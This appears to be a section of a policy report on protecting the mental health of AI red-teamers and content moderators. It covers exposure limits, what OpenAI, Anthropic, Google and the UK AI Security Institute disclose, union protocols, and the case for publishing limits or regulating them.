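An auditor needs to check how protective measures work in practice as well as whether they exist. An employer of content moderators, for example, could truthfully have told an auditor that it offered an opt-out, blurring and therapy, yet moderators have described problems with all three. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty workers in six countries. Its report *The People Behind the Screens* quotes two moderators who could switch off the worst content, but doing so often left them with few or no tasks, and the company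 then treated them as inactive and did not pay them. Others had blurring tools but turned them off because they couldn't label blurred images precisely enough to meet their targets. One could book a therapist, but said the therapist was only there to assess whether staff were still fit to work.

Limits can also fail to protect staff. Many of the moderators watched videos at double or triple speed, and at one site they had to follow two streams at once, so a limit of one hour a day could allow several hours of footage. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to a single worker who seemed to be the best at it. The team's average exposure would not have shown this, so an auditor should also ask for the highest individual figure.

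In a team of six, a report of no refusals may mean that everyone was content with the work or that everyone was afraid to object. The auditor can ask how many people managers approached, combine figures from several years, and speak privately to people who have left.

Some organisations will answer a question about staff by citing a general standard, such as ISO 45003 or the generative AI profile, a voluntary risk management guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The auditor should then ask the organisation which clause it relied on and what it changed as a result.

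### What developers and evaluators have published

The fullest account from OpenAI is by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They acknowledge that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, particularly to members of marginalised groups, and they call "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent" crucial. But they don't say what the resources are, how much OpenAI pays, how long anyone spends on harmful content, or whether a red-teamer can decline a topic.

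"OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems" describes the testing itself in detail. It compares four levels of access to a model, from an early version without safeguards to the finished product. The disadvantages it lists for the early version include that it is harder to use and unlike what the public will get. It does not list the possibility that testers will see worse material, which would be an obvious reason to set a lower exposure limit for such work. It also describes the instructions that red-teamers may receive, which cover the model, its safeguards, the interface and how to record results. OpenAI could add an exposure limit and a stop rule to those instructions with very little effort.

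OpenAI also warns some applicants about content. Its notice for an *Abuse Investigator, Child Safety* mentions possible exposure to "sensitive and disturbing material, including sexual or violent content", and its notice for a *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* states that the role includes reviewing sensitive content. The notice for a *Researcher, Multimodal Safety* lists "mental health and wellness support" as a benefit, alongside office meals and help with relocation. This support may help someone who becomes ill, but it does not reduce anyone's exposure to disturbing material.

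The clearest warning is in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026). The job involves responding to abuse material that people make or seek through Anthropic's products, so it is closer to moderation than to red teaming. Anthropic tells applicants that they will "regularly" encounter explicit sexual content involving minors, asks them to consider this carefully before applying, and offers "access to wellness resources and support". Applicants would know what kind of material to expect but not how much, since "regularly" could mean twenty minutes a week or four hours a day.

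The analyst will also manage, train and check the work of "review partners", who are probably outside firms. Anthropic promises support to "team members" and says that reviews should have "appropriate support structures", but it doesn't say whether the partners' reviewers get the same help as its own staff. The notice lists the analyst's salary as $245,000 to $285,000 a year but doesn't list the reviewers' pay. The analyst must also monitor turnaround times. If the same person is responsible for the reviewers' welfare, an auditor should ask what happens when the two duties conflict. However, Anthropic would prefer candidates who have designed support for people who review harmful material, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

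Google's job advertisement *Manager, Content Adversarial Red Team* lists "be exposed to graphic, controversial, or upsetting content" among the responsibilities, and its *Senior Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* has almost the same line. Google DeepMind's *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility* opens with a similar warning. Telling people this before they apply is honest, but when exposure is a listed duty, a tester who declines some material may appear to be failing at the job. An applicant should ask how the duty fits with a right to refuse. Google's 2024 advertisement *Technical Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* also sought someone to turn testing approaches into "instructions to vendor teams". Contractors may therefore have carried out many of the tests, and a warning in an advertisement for Google's own staff would not have reached them.

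The UK government's AI Security Institute has published less about exposure in its recruitment. Its job notice *Misuse Red Team*, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, does not mention harmful material, exposure limits or psychological support. Much of the team's work is building software that attacks models automatically, so recruits may read few harmful outputs, but an applicant cannot tell from the notice. Selection normally includes conversations with the team lead, which would be a good time to ask. The institute says its listed benefits apply to direct employees and may differ for people on secondment, and it attaches the same condition to a job studying AI's effects on society.

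The table summarises these statements and adds the unions' demands for comparison. "None" means that the statement contains no figure, not that the organisation has no limit.

| Organisation | Commitment or statement | Number given | Coverage of contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ahmad and colleagues call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent crucial | None | Concerns outside red-teamers, but gives no terms |
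| Anthropic | Warning to child safety analysts, with "wellness resources and support" | None | Unclear for "review partners" |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Warnings that red-team staff may see graphic or upsetting content | None in the warnings | The warnings address applicants for the companies' own jobs |
| AI Security Institute | Safeguards for authorised testing of abuse material will "protect the wellbeing of researchers", in AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* | None | Job benefits may differ for secondees |
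| UNI Global Union (a demand, not an employer's promise) | Exposure limits, reassignment without penalty and independent therapists | One hour a day, five hours a week, and 24 months of support after the contract | Yes, throughout the supply chain |

An outsider should not count statements by individual employees as commitments. Pendse and colleagues recount in a paper that four red-teamers from Meta told the DEFCON hacking conference in 2024 to "be kind to your red teams". This shows that people inside Meta recognised the problem, but it does not bind the company. Likewise, one of the researchers who wrote that paper works for Microsoft, but her recommendations are not Microsoft's policy.

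Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse in areas such as explosives, nuclear weapons and cybercrime (*Help wanted*, 2026). Someone comparing such offers could learn each salary from the advertisement, but would usually have to ask about the exposure involved.

### What frontier safety policies cover

Leading AI developers have published policies on when a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them and identifies nine common elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's files, and conditions for halting development. None of the nine concerns risk to the staff who do the testing. An individual policy could still mention this risk, since METR was looking for what the policies share. Companies have also revised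 some of the policies since the comparison.

These policies do cover staff who report that the company has broken its own rules. In the versions METR examined, Anthropic let employees report anonymously, OpenAI promised to investigate reports, and Microsoft offered both anonymity and protection from retaliation. But the policies are about danger to the public, so these channels may not help a tester whose manager has doubled the team's exposure.

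Nine of the twelve companies defined capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development, which shows that developers can commit to limits in advance. Anthropic also committed to having a third party check, about once a year, whether it had followed its main procedures, and to publishing information about reported breaches. A company whose reviewer already checks one set of limits could add limits on staff exposure to the review. That check would show whether managers kept to the limit, but not whether the limit was low enough to protect staff.

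### When silence is evidence

An auditor's report should distinguish between measures an organisation has not published and measures it has not taken. Companies write job advertisements to attract applicants, and leave out many of their practices. For example, in its 2022 crowdworker study, Anthropic described letting reviewers skip transcripts and paying them by time, neither of which would appear in a typical job notice.

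An outsider can learn more from a company's silence after a direct question than from its silence when nobody has asked. A company with a sensible limit on the risks staff may be asked to accept has good reason to tell a worried applicant, since the answer is short and makes the job more attractive. If the recruiter doesn't know, the applicant can ask them to find out. If the company refuses to say, the limit may still exist, but the applicant should decide as if it did not, because they cannot hold a manager to a limit they have never seen.

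For each question, the auditor can record whether the organisation published an answer, showed the document in private, declined to answer, or confirmed that it had no such arrangement. An organisation that admits it has no limit needs to write one. If it declines to answer, it may have good arrangements but be withholding them on legal advice, so the auditor should explain how the documents will stay confidential and ask again. Published claims also need checking, because a policy can look more generous in writing than it is in practice, as the moderators' opt-out would have.

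### The union and industry standards

UNI's protocols are the most specific standard on exposure among these documents. In June 2025 an alliance of moderators' unions asked TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt such protections for everyone in their supply chains, according to UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025). Besides the hourly limits, the unions want employers to abolish quotas for the worst content, offer each worker at least one 45-minute counselling session a month, and let workers elect safety committees. They also want confidentiality agreements not to cover health, safety or working conditions.

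UNI says its hourly limit mirrors good practice in emergency services, but its examples from those services are rotations "after a set time", debriefings and counselling, and none gives a number of hours. With a cap of one hour a day, a worker who reached the full five hours a week would see the worst material every working day, and distress rose most at daily exposure among the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed. UNI also recommends compulsory debriefing, although single-session debriefing has had poor results in trials. An organisation could adopt the five-hour ceiling but allow exposure on only two or three days a week. If the daily cap stays at one hour, the weekly total would then be two or three hours.

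UNI reports that complaints about mental health were half as common among moderators who felt adequately trained. The training may have protected them, or better employers may have provided both good training and lighter work. UNI also has an interest in the outcome, since the last of its protocols is the right to organise a union. Its evidence is still worth considering, because few other organisations have asked moderators in several countries what happens when they use the protections they are offered.

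The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has written guidelines for companies that buy data labelling. It tells them to pay at least a living wage, try out a task before launching it, and give workers a regular way to raise problems. A company could also use the trial to find out how disturbing the material is before hundreds of people have to label it.

### Whether to publish the limits

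The main reason to publish limits is to let applicants and contractors compare employers before accepting work. A contractor in Nairobi who knows the client's limit is five hours can object when a supervisor asks for eight. Publication also makes it harder for a company to raise a limit quietly during a busy month.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Ahmad and colleagues point out that red teaming can produce new ways around a model's safeguards, and that developers need strict control over who learns them. A list of the people who can use an unprotected model would help a blackmailer. Publishing refusals for a four-person team could identify whoever refused. If a company published a weekly limit of five weighted hours per person and a team size of ten, competitors could calculate that its staff can review at most 50 weighted hours of material a week.

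None of this justifies hiding the ceiling itself. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that testers may view violent images for two and a half hours a week. The ceiling may reveal that a company can do embarrassingly little human testing, but the public has an interest in knowing that. A stronger objection to publishing it is that other companies may copy the number because they assume it has been proven safe. The company should therefore explain how it chose the number and state that nobody has established a safe level of exposure.

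Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks. They must also publish summaries, without sensitive details, where these help to assess or reduce risks. A testing organisation could similarly publish its limits, its rules on refusal and its coverage of contractors, and show names, project details and individual logs only to an auditor or regulator.

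### Voluntary standards or regulation

Voluntary standards suit a field with so little evidence. A company can lower its limit next month if a new study appears, whereas a legislature might take years. Companies could also treat a legal maximum as a target, as they could any other written limit.

Companies can drop voluntary promises that become hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause training. Outsourcing weakens such promises further. UNI Global Union reports that technology companies largely determine moderators' training, tools and targets even though other firms employ them, and that some workers who raised concerns faced threats to move the contract to another country. In UNI's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions*, its general secretary, Christy Hoffman, accused companies of "hiding behind outsourcing". The Institute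 for Human Rights and Business thinks the law has fallen behind (*Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, 2025).

Factory safety laws often followed visible disasters. Public anger over the 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist fire, which killed 146 garment workers in New York, helped bring about reform. Pendse and colleagues use the fire to explain how a single event can create support for safer workplaces. Red teaming is unlikely to produce such an event. A tester who stops sleeping is at home when it happens, is often bound by a confidentiality agreement, and may not connect the problem with the job. If legislators wait for a visible catastrophe, many people could become ill before they act.

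Collective agreements are a middle course. Teleperformance, an outsourcing company with about 490,000 workers, signed a global agreement with UNI in 2022, and its moderators in Colombia have since negotiated a collective agreement. Workers can enforce such agreements without waiting for a new law, and can renegotiate the numbers as evidence improves. Such agreements do little for a freelance red-teamer who works alone for a month and belongs to no union.

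For now, the law should require a process rather than a set number of hours. Employers would have to set a written limit before hazardous work starts, apply it to contractors, record exposure, protect people who refuse, and open their records to inspectors. California's SB 53 takes a somewhat similar approach to public risk. Large developers choose their own thresholds but have to publish their framework and explain any material change within 30 days. Under a similar rule on staff, a company could comply by publishing a limit of 40 hours a week, but it would have to defend that number to applicants, unions and inspectors, and would still owe a duty of care to workers who became ill within the limit. The duty should fall on the developer that commissions the work as well as the firm that employs the testers, or developers could avoid it by sending the work abroad.
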